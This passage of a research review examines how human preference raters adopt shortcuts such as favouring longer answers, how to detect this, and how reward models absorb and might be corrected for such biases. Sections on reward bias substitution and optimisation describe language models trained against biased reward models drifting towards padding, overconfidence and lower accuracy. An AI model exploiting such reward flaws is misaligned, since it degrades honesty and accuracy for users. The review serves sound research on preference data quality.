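Suppose raters score single answers and the cues predict quality with an Re of 0.8. A careful but erratic rater might have a G of 0.95 and an Rs of 0.7, which gives an accuracy of 0.53. A rater who scores purely by length has an Rs of 1, and if G is 0.6, their accuracy is 0.48. Their accuracy is similar, but the erratic rater needs to be more consistent, while the length-based rater needs to use different cues. Checks that reward consistency would favour the length-based rater.

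Preference labels are choices between two answers, so the usual tool is logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing the left answer = side + a × difference in substance + b × difference in length

"Side" measures a habit of picking the left or right answer, a is the weight on substance, and b is the weight on length. A rater who always picks the longer answer has a very large b and a near-zero a. Estimating these weights takes dozens of judgements per rater, and more as the number of cues grows. It also requires a separate measure of substance, such as experts' scores.

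### What people say they use

Asking raters which cues they use takes less work, but their answers may be wrong. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked 35 British doctors how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients, who varied on 13 cues. In an interview afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced them. Usable data came from 33 doctors for the prescribing task and 34 for the interview.

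| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe | Doctors whose decisions clearly showed this |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 of 34 | 31 of 33 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient wants the treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |

Most doctors believed they had used more cues than they had. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors matter but find it too hard to weigh them all at once. Some of the gap may be statistical, since the second column counts only statistically significant weights. A doctor could have given family history a small weight that 130 cases were too few to detect.

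Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but often wrong when they said they had used one. A rater's claim to have checked the facts may therefore be poor evidence that they did. Raters might be less frank than the doctors about cues they are not supposed to use, because they could lose work by admitting to a shortcut.

People may recognise their own policy more easily than they can describe it. Dhami and Mumpower report that participants were quite good at picking out their own cue weights from a set that included other people's. Researchers could show raters several descriptions of how people choose between AI answers and ask which fits them best.

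### Limits of the regression

Policy capturing is less reliable when cues usually occur together. Evans and colleagues generated their patients at random so that no two cues had a correlation above 0.20, but real AI answers usually cover more when they are longer. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that common measures of a cue's importance often disagree when cues are correlated. It recommends the raw regression weight, the expected change in a rating when one cue changes by one unit. These weights are easier to compare between sets of cases, but no statistic can reliably separate length from completeness if the two almost always rise together.

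The formula may also have the wrong shape. A rater might ignore length until one answer is twice as long as the other and then always pick the longer one. A single weight on length would make this rule look like a mild preference. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a linear formula can distort conclusions about which criteria matter most, and offers a method that assumes only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. That assumption would fail for a rater who prefers longer answers only up to a point.

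Hammond came to regret overemphasising regression as a model of how people combine cues. A weighted sum can predict someone's choices well even if the person considers one cue at a time and never adds anything up. The weights also don't show whether the person uses a cue as a shortcut or values it for itself.

### Do the weights change during a session?

To test whether a rule forms partway through a task, researchers can let the weights change with an item's position:

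log-odds of choosing the left answer = side + (a + c × t) × difference in substance + (b + d × t) × difference in length

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end, d is the change in the weight on length, and c is the change in the weight on substance.

The table shows the results this regression should give if raters start out reading carefully and picking the better answer 75% of the time. As before, the answers in each pair differ by one unit of substance and one unit of length.

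| By the end of the session | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 1.10 | 0 |
| Practice has raised accuracy to 85% | 1.73 | 0 |
| 40% of choices have become guesses | 0.62 | 0 |
| 40% of choices always favour the longer answer | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The weight on substance falls whether raters start guessing or start using the shortcut. Only the shortcut raises d, the weight on length, so a rise in d distinguishes the shortcut from guessing.

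Hearing researchers already use tests like this. In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, 152 people learned to tell sounds apart, and they gave significantly more weight to the rewarded feature in the last block of trials than in the first. The method can therefore detect people learning to use a cue, although in this study the task rewarded that cue.

A straight-line change only roughly describes a rater who suddenly adopts a rule at item 60. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, an animal study, let each weight move by a small random step after every trial and estimated the size of the steps from the data. The model also included side bias and the influence of the previous choice. A model of raters needs the same controls, because a rater who tends to alternate between left and right could otherwise seem to be following a cue.

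Estimates for neighbouring trials are almost copies of each other, so treating them as separate evidence would make chance changes look significant. The hearing researchers calculated each animal's change from start to end and tested those changes. A study of 50 raters should likewise test 50 changes, one per rater, even if the raters made 10,000 choices.

Welz and Alfons look for a sudden change in how a person answers a questionnaire. They train a neural network to reconstruct each person's answers from the patterns in everyone's data, which it does badly when someone answers at random. They combine the reconstruction errors with a measure of repeated answers and search for the item at which both change. Their method also limits how often it wrongly flags attentive people.

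This method would probably miss a rater who switches to a length rule, because that rater's choices become more predictable without becoming repetitive. But researchers could adapt it by recording whether the rater chose the longer answer each time and looking for a point where the pattern changes. Each rater would need to see the pairs in a random order, or a run of unusually good long answers could look like a new rule.

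An average can also hide changes in individuals. If half the raters come to rely on length and half learn to distrust it, the average d is zero. Researchers should therefore estimate both the average d and how much d varies between raters. None of these tests can detect a rule that a rater brought from a previous job and used from the first item, since its weight would never change.

### Conflict pairs and repeated items

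Conflict pairs reveal a length rule more directly. A careful rater should do about equally well whether the better answer is longer or shorter, while a rater who goes by length will do very well on one kind of pair and very badly on the other. Someone who guesses will score about 50% on both. Reporting the two scores separately improves on a single test score and takes little extra work.

Good pairs are hard to make. Padding should add words without adding substance, and the lengthened legal answers in *JudgmentBench* may not have met that standard. Independent readers should confirm that the shorter answer is still better. Too many odd-looking pairs could also alert raters to the test.

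Repeated items measure inconsistency, which is a different problem from a private rule. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical cases, including seven duplicates. In such studies, most people's two sets of judgements match only moderately well. Repeating a pair with the answers on opposite sides can expose a rater who always picks the left answer, but a rater who always picks the longer one will pass, just as a rater using a crude rule can pass Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency test.

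Repeats are most useful when the rater sees a conflict pair once early and once late. A rater who started favouring longer answers in between would switch from the better answer to the longer one. A single switch could be an accident, so switches to the longer answer are evidence of a rule only if they clearly outnumber switches away from it. Raters may also remember a distinctive pair and repeat their earlier choice, which would hide a change in how they judge.

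### Reading times, explanations and group differences

Paradata can show that a rater didn't read enough to make a careful choice. At 250 words a minute, two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read, so a rater who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both in full. Mouse tracking like PreferRead's can also show which parts a rater uncovered. However, a fast choice can still be sound, and a rater who takes four minutes may have spent most of them away from the task. Paradata are most informative when analyzed alongside the choices. If a rater gets faster while favoring length more heavily, a shortcut becomes more likely.

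Asking raters to think aloud can reveal cues that researchers hadn't considered, such as opening praise that makes a rater distrust an answer. The method works best for finding ideas to test in a larger group, since raters' explanations can be as unreliable as those in Wu's experiment with swapped answers.

In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning when two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Researchers could use the same check on raters by matching those paid by the hour with those paid per item who do equally well on pairs of equal length, then comparing their results on conflict pairs. If one group chose the better answer 70% of the time and the other 45%, skill alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The check requires many raters in each group and would not detect a rule that both groups used equally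 often.

### Tests of the reward model

The most direct test of a reward model is to change one cue in an answer and compare the scores, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. This can show that the cue affects the score, but not that the model learned it from raters.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to change the tone of 1% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset without changing their meaning. A reward model trained on that dataset agreed with 74% of the human choices before the rewriting and about 71% after. Of the features they tested, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the answer people preferred became less positive, the reward model's odds of switching to the other answer rose by about 13%.

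Revel and colleagues also developed a way to measure many features at once, which they call feature imprint. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence. They then estimated

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (imprint of each feature × whether the text has it) + error

The imprint is the number of points a feature adds to the score when the other measured features stay the same. It was measured for a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons and for an earlier version trained only on other data.

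| Feature | Imprint before training on Anthropic's data | Imprint afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Both models rewarded eloquence, but the earlier one rewarded it more, so the preference probably came from somewhere other than Anthropic's raters. Researchers who tested only the later model might have blamed those raters. Comparing the two models helps trace a shortcut by separating what a set of labels taught the model from what it already favoured.

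The later model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The raters may have made mistakes in the latter pairs, or the two AI models may share a bias that the raters don't have. Slow human ratings of a sample could help determine which. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that different AI labellers sometimes disagree about the features, and that their method doesn't systematically find the unintended features worth testing.

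Another approach is to build the reward model from readable parts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model whose score is a sum of features with visible weights. For example, one feature responds to offers of guidance and support and slightly raises the score. A developer could look for a feature that responds to padding, although the features' names are summaries of examples and don't always fit.

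### Finding cues that nobody thought to test

All these tests start with a suspected cue. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that searches for cues automatically:

1. Convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features.
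3. Have a language model look at examples of each feature and name it, then check the name on new pairs.
4. Use regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first three steps use only the answers and show which preferences a dataset could measure. For example, ratings cannot reveal a preference for lists if none of the answers contain one. The fourth step shows which of these preferences the raters expressed.

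Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In Chatbot Arena votes, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In Anthropic's comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

Movva and colleagues compared some of the features with reasons raters had written for their choices. At least one of the four features found in a pair matched the rater's reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features not present. Raters' explanations can be wrong, so this supports the method only moderately.

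These features can be easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as left-leaning or in the centre, so hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely cause. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic on questions where it is relevant.

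The features are correlations, but Movva and colleagues tested one by changing the labels. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes chose correctly on 8.9% of safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%. This is strong evidence that those labels had shaped the model's behaviour, although voters may have sincerely wanted the answers they chose.

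Researchers looking for a length rule would have to drop the method's usual control for length. They could also run the last step separately on early and late labels, which might reveal a new cue nobody had suspected. An older method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), summarises preference data as a list of written principles. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method, including the preference for unsafe answers that the older one missed.

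### An audit plan for raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed, but not tested, a plan to detect changes in raters' preferences caused by stressful work. Many of the signs they propose would also help detect effort-saving rules. They would look for changes within a rater's session, larger changes on distressing topics, and many raters changing at once after an event such as new instructions. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for the topic, the AI model and the instructions.

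These tests need records that outsiders rarely have. Public datasets often include the time of each rating, but they don't reliably identify the rater or list breaks and earlier assignments. Without rater identities, a change in the labels could mean that different people had started work.

The plan therefore also includes a test of finished language models. It would give each model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. The proposed pilot would compare three stages of one public model, Tulu 3. It would test only the measurements and could not show that raters' stress caused a pattern, especially because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for part of that model's training.

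### An experiment from rater to reward model

An experiment that follows the same raters from their first choices to the finished reward model could test both whether they develop a rule and whether the model learns it. It would work as follows:

1. Give every rater a session of the same length, and put the pairs in a different random order for each person. Randomise which answer appears on the left.
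2. Record the rater's identity, the time and position of each choice, and any breaks.
3. Scatter conflict pairs through the first and last parts of the session, so that each pair comes early for some raters and late for others.
4. Train one reward model on the early labels and another on the late labels, using the same starting model, raters, pairs and number of labels.
5. Compare the two models on conflict pairs kept out of training, and on answers edited to change only the cue.
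6. Collect slow ratings of a small set of pairs, in which people read both answers fully, check important claims and write down their reasons before choosing.

Random order matters because a fixed order, like that of the batches in Beck and colleagues' tweet study, mixes the effect of an item's position with the effect of the items before it. A fixed session length prevents careful raters from leaving early, which would make the late labels look worse. Giving a random half of the raters a long break before the last part would help separate fatigue from a learned rule, which should be more likely than fatigue to persist after the break.

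Each reward model should be trained several times, because training runs on identical labels can differ by chance. The slow ratings should include both early and late choices, and the people giving them should not know which are which.

### How many judgements would it take?

Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 45% of conflict pairs early in the session and 55% late in the session. If everyone else kept choosing as before, about 18% of choices would have to switch to "always pick the longer answer" to produce this change. The number of independent judgements needed in each part is approximately

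n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a five-point change, from 47.5% to 52.5%, would take about 1,570 judgements in each part. That may be a more realistic target, since the changes in Beck and colleagues' study were even smaller.

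Judgements from the same person are not independent, so repeated ratings usually increase the number needed. A standard correction multiplies it by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is how strongly one rater's judgements resemble each other. With 20 judgements per rater in each part and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and 390 becomes about 1,130 judgements from 57 raters. Using the same people early and late recovers some of this loss, because a lasting taste for long answers affects both parts equally. Differences in how much people change remain.

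Shared working conditions can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if raters work in groups of 200 and ρ within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real figure for preference rating, but recruiting from several suppliers would be a sensible precaution.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
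|---|---|
| Late choices and the late reward model both favour the longer answer more, while slow ratings favour the shorter one | Raters developed a shortcut and the reward model learned it |
| Late choices favour the longer answer more, and slow ratings do too | Raters learned to value something in the longer answers |
| Late choices favour the longer answer more, but the two reward models are alike | Other labels outweighed the rule, or the test of the models was too weak |
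| Late choices are less accurate on every kind of pair, and a break restores accuracy | Raters were tired and made more mistakes |
| Early and late choices both favour the longer answer, while slow ratings do not | Raters brought the shortcut with them or adopted it almost at once |
| Early and late choices are alike, but the reward models differ | Chance, or a change in some cue that the conflict pairs did not test |

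The first result would be the best evidence for every step from a rater's habit to a reward model's score, but it would still depend on accepting the slow ratings as the better guide.

Finding no change would be less decisive. With 390 independent judgements in each part, the experiment would usually detect a ten-point change but often miss a three-point one. Missing a small change matters because strong optimisation can turn a small preference in a reward model into a large change in what a language model writes.

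## What reduces the influence of shortcuts, and at what cost?

Developers can try to prevent shortcuts while people are rating, or correct the labels and the reward model afterwards. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on surveys or other labelling work, and they usually measured speed, accuracy or agreement rather than reliance on a cue such as length. Some remedies change the data without changing how people judge.

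### Instructions, breaks and order

Survey designers try to keep questions at an eighth-grade reading level or below and put definitions in the question itself because people rarely click on links to them. Eckman and colleagues expected the same practices to improve labels but knew of no research on whether they do. Layout can also matter, as Kern and colleagues found when they split two labels across separate screens.

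The closest test of better instructions is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which had people check preference labels in three ways and trained a reward model on each resulting set.

| What the people checking had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before any checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
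| Also search engines and AI assistants, with rules for using them | 74.2 |

The guidelines added 0.7 points, hardly more than the 0.6-point differences the researchers allowed between the three sets of pairs beforehand. The tools had a clearer effect. People had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, which makes it harder to judge a pair at a glance. But the scores measure general quality, so they don't show whether anyone relied less on length.

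I found no comparable test of shorter sessions. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a project that labelled 3,000 Bangla memes, used blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. It also limited each person to about 40 to 50 memes in a six- to seven-hour day, because annotators had reported losing concentration beyond that. No group worked without these limits, so their effect is unknown. Breaks should reduce fatigue more than they reduce reliance on a learned rule. The Setswana students studied by Abdulmumin and colleagues agreed less and less even though they spread the work over ten weeks.

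Giving each rater a different random order keeps any one order from affecting everyone, but it doesn't reduce the number of shortcut labels. If every rater starts judging by length after 60 of 100 pairs, the last 40 pairs in a fixed order get only shortcut labels. With random orders, about 40% of the labels on every pair are shortcut labels, and the total is the same. Random order also rules out active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item that would most help the model.

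A "don't know" option lets raters record that they have no preference between, say, two greetings. Few labelers used it in the experiment described earlier. In another study that Eckman and colleagues describe, the trained model struggled with the same kinds of text in which people had marked more labels as uncertain. Keeping these answers therefore gives developers useful information, but OpenAI dropped its raters' ties before training.

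### Asking people to slow down

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) describes six experiments with a message for people who answered too fast. Anyone who took less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question was asked whether they wanted to reconsider. Among people who sped at least once, the message reduced later speeding by roughly 10% to 24%. One message worked about as well as repeated ones, and very few people abandoned the survey.

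Messages that slowed people down did not make them more accurate overall. In an experiment with seven arithmetic questions, 22.6% of people who got the messages answered at least six correctly, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. Among people with some college education, the share was 22.2% with messages and 16.0% without, but people with less education and people with degrees did no better with messages. Because the researchers compared three education groups, the one improvement could be due to chance. The messages also reduced straightlining in only one of four experiments.

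Half the participants in the arithmetic experiment were asked to promise to read carefully, and 99% of them agreed. Those asked sped on an average of 2.0 questions, compared with 2.4 for the others. Straightlining fell to 6.2% among people who had both the promise and the messages, but stayed at about 12% or 13% among those who had only one or neither. A promise is easy to add, so it seems worth testing on raters.

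Requiring a minimum reading time is riskier. At 350 milliseconds per word, a rater would have to spend at least 4 minutes 40 seconds on two 400-word answers. A rater who knew the rule could choose by length and then wait, and the developer could no longer use short reading times as a warning sign.

### Easy examples and written reasons

In *Annotation Curricula*, Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021) tested whether starting with easy items helps people learn a labelling task. Forty volunteers matched tweets about Covid-19 to one of six misconceptions. After ten practice items, each person labelled 50 more in one of four orders. People who went from easiest to hardest took 21.2 seconds per tweet, while those given a random order took 27.3. Accuracy was about the same, at 85.6% and 84.7%.

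The time saving is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the test appears to have treated each group's 500 answers as independent even though they came from only ten people. The researchers also knew how hard each item was because they had designed the wrong options. When they instead used a model to predict each person's labelling time during the task, the saving was not statistically significant.

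Easy examples could teach raters that a glance is enough, because many pairs are easy only in that the better answer is visibly fuller or tidier. Starting with conflict pairs and explaining each correct choice might work better, but this needs testing. Lee and colleagues warn that easy-first ordering may bore people, and that a project that labels only part of its material could end up with too few hard items.

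Requiring raters to write reasons might make them think before choosing, or might only make them justify a choice they have already made. Wu's experiment showed that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of which happened. There seems to be no controlled test of whether writing reasons reduces reliance on length. Writing them also adds time to every comparison.

### Drawing on personal experience

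In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tried to change what people think about before they rate. Participants read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. An AI interviewer then asked them, in up to five exchanges, about their own connection to the subject. A language model turned their replies into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating ten posts for harm.

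A control group rated the same posts without the story, interview or account. Both groups wrote at least 50 words explaining each rating, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of written reasons.

| Measure | With the interview (60 people) | Without it (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average spread of ratings for a post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
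| Agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Explanations based only on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Median session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |

The spread is 0 if everyone gives a post the same rating and 2.32 if all five ratings are equally common. The figures for explanations come from 24 of the participants.

The interview seems to have changed how people judged, since their explanations drew more on their own lives. But they may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues argue that such guessing would have made the ratings more alike, but they spread out. This reasonably answers the worry that people felt pushed towards harsher ratings, but the ratings could also have spread out because people felt they should sound personal.

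The change also differed by topic. Ratings of posts about religion became harsher with little change in spread, while ratings of posts about gender became more varied but kept the same average. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers wrote these posts so that people's backgrounds would affect how they read them.

It is unclear whether the new ratings were better, because there was no slower verdict to compare them with. A wider spread of ratings may be more accurate if the developer wants to know what a community thinks, but it is a nuisance if raters are supposed to apply a company's policy. The interview also led several people to disclose painful experiences, and a developer could use a similar interview to push ratings in a chosen direction.

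### Rubrics as public rules

A rubric replaces a rater's private rule, which nobody else can examine or change, with a public one. If the rubric gives too much weight to completeness, anyone who reads it can object, and the developer can change it.

However, experts often notice things they can't easily put into words. A lawyer may sense that a clause would antagonise the other side, although no criterion mentions it. This may partly explain why rubric scores did worse than overall choices in *JudgmentBench*.

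Mistakes in a rubric also affect every rater who follows it, whereas raters' opposing private rules can cancel out. Examples in the instructions carry a similar risk, since Eckman and colleagues report that labelers sometimes rely on them too heavily. One compromise is to ask raters for both rubric scores and an overall choice, then review the pairs where the two conflict. This would capture some of what the rubric misses but give raters more work.

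### Paying raters to agree

Bonuses for agreeing with other raters are attractive because they require no expert verdicts. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that these bonuses can reward raters who do no real evaluation, if they can coordinate on something easy to observe. Length is an obvious candidate, as in the earlier example of raters scored on agreement with a colleague.

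*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, proving that payments can generally make honest reporting more profitable than any other stable pattern of behaviour. But the people in its model already have the information they are asked to report, whereas a rater has to spend time reading to get it.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of ratings against a trusted evaluator's verdicts and paying for the rest unconditionally. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than many agreement schemes and uses fewer trusted verdicts.

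The checks must include enough conflict pairs, or a length rule will earn more than careful reading, however large the bonus. If the longer answer is better in only half of the checked pairs, a careful rater who is right 75% of the time has a 25-point advantage. Suppose a company checks one pair in ten, and a rater would want an extra 50 cents to read each pair carefully. The bonus for a correct answer on a checked pair must then exceed

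0.50 / (0.10 × 0.25) = $20

Checking more pairs would allow a smaller bonus but require more expert time.

### Filtering the labels

Survey researchers give more weight to people from under-represented groups, and Eckman and colleagues suggest testing this on labels. Weighting could make the ratings more representative, but it would not remove a shortcut that every group uses. Removing inconsistent raters may even favour people who follow a crude rule.

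Another option is to compare existing labels with a smaller set that people have checked carefully. Liu and colleagues used AI judges and reward models guided by such a set to select 26 million pairs from a collection of 40 million. One of the resulting reward models scored 86.5% on a test where style favours the worse answer, up from 49.3% for its predecessor. The new model also had much more training data, so filtering may not explain the whole improvement. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

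The model that scored 86.5% was also among those that Fein and colleagues found to penalise padding.

### Correcting the reward model

Fein and colleagues developed a way to correct a finished reward model without retraining it, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. Before it calculates a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The method finds the part of this list that corresponds to a cue and removes it:

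1. Collect examples with and without the cue, such as padded and concise versions of the same correct answer.
2. Average the lists for each version, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, associated with the cue.
3. For each new answer, take its list, h, and subtract the part that lies along p:

   corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

4. Calculate the score from the corrected list.

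Setting α to 1 removes all of the measured direction, and a smaller value removes only some of it.

The method reduced length bias and the penalty for hedging in all five reward models, and reduced the effect of an answer's position in three. In the older model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad benchmark. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

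Average accuracy on the broad benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly harm performance, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. That is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the public leaderboard.

The method could not make the reward models less favourable to users' wrong suggestions without also making them less favourable to correct ones or causing other problems. The reward models also remained sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues consider these styles too entangled with content for a simple correction.

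Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, or word fragments. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so the penalty discourages them.

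Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have thought the correction had worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on what a language model writes once optimised for the corrected score. None of the 30 published mitigation studies it reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. The paper recommends optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward and tracking their answers' length, confidence, agreement with users and accuracy, which takes more computing than an ordinary benchmark.

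### AI judges

AI judges don't get bored and cost less than people, but they have their own biases. GPT-4 favoured bold text and lists more strongly than people did, and Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that language models show many human response biases. If one AI judge labels a whole dataset, no other raters offset its biases.

Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several AI judges and randomised the order of the answers, but filtering by AI judges alone raised their reward model's score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points. Newer models may well do better. AI judges are easier to test than people, since a developer can give them thousands of conflict pairs at little cost, but people still have to decide which answers in those pairs are better.

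### Removing something people value

Any correction can remove a feature that raters would still want after reflection. The counterexamples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added, for instance, made reward models undervalue lists that people liked. Fein and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested whether reward models preferred high stated confidence for correct answers and low stated confidence for wrong ones. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

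Reducing a correction's strength helps when it goes too far, but generally can't repair a correction that targets something useful. In the earlier worked example, length had a weight of 0.97. Suppose careful ratings showed that the weight should be 0.40, because the longer answers contained useful detail. The right correction would subtract 0.57. Subtracting the full 0.97 would take away 1.20 points that an answer with three extra units of length deserved. The developer needs the careful ratings because the original labels alone can't show how much to subtract.
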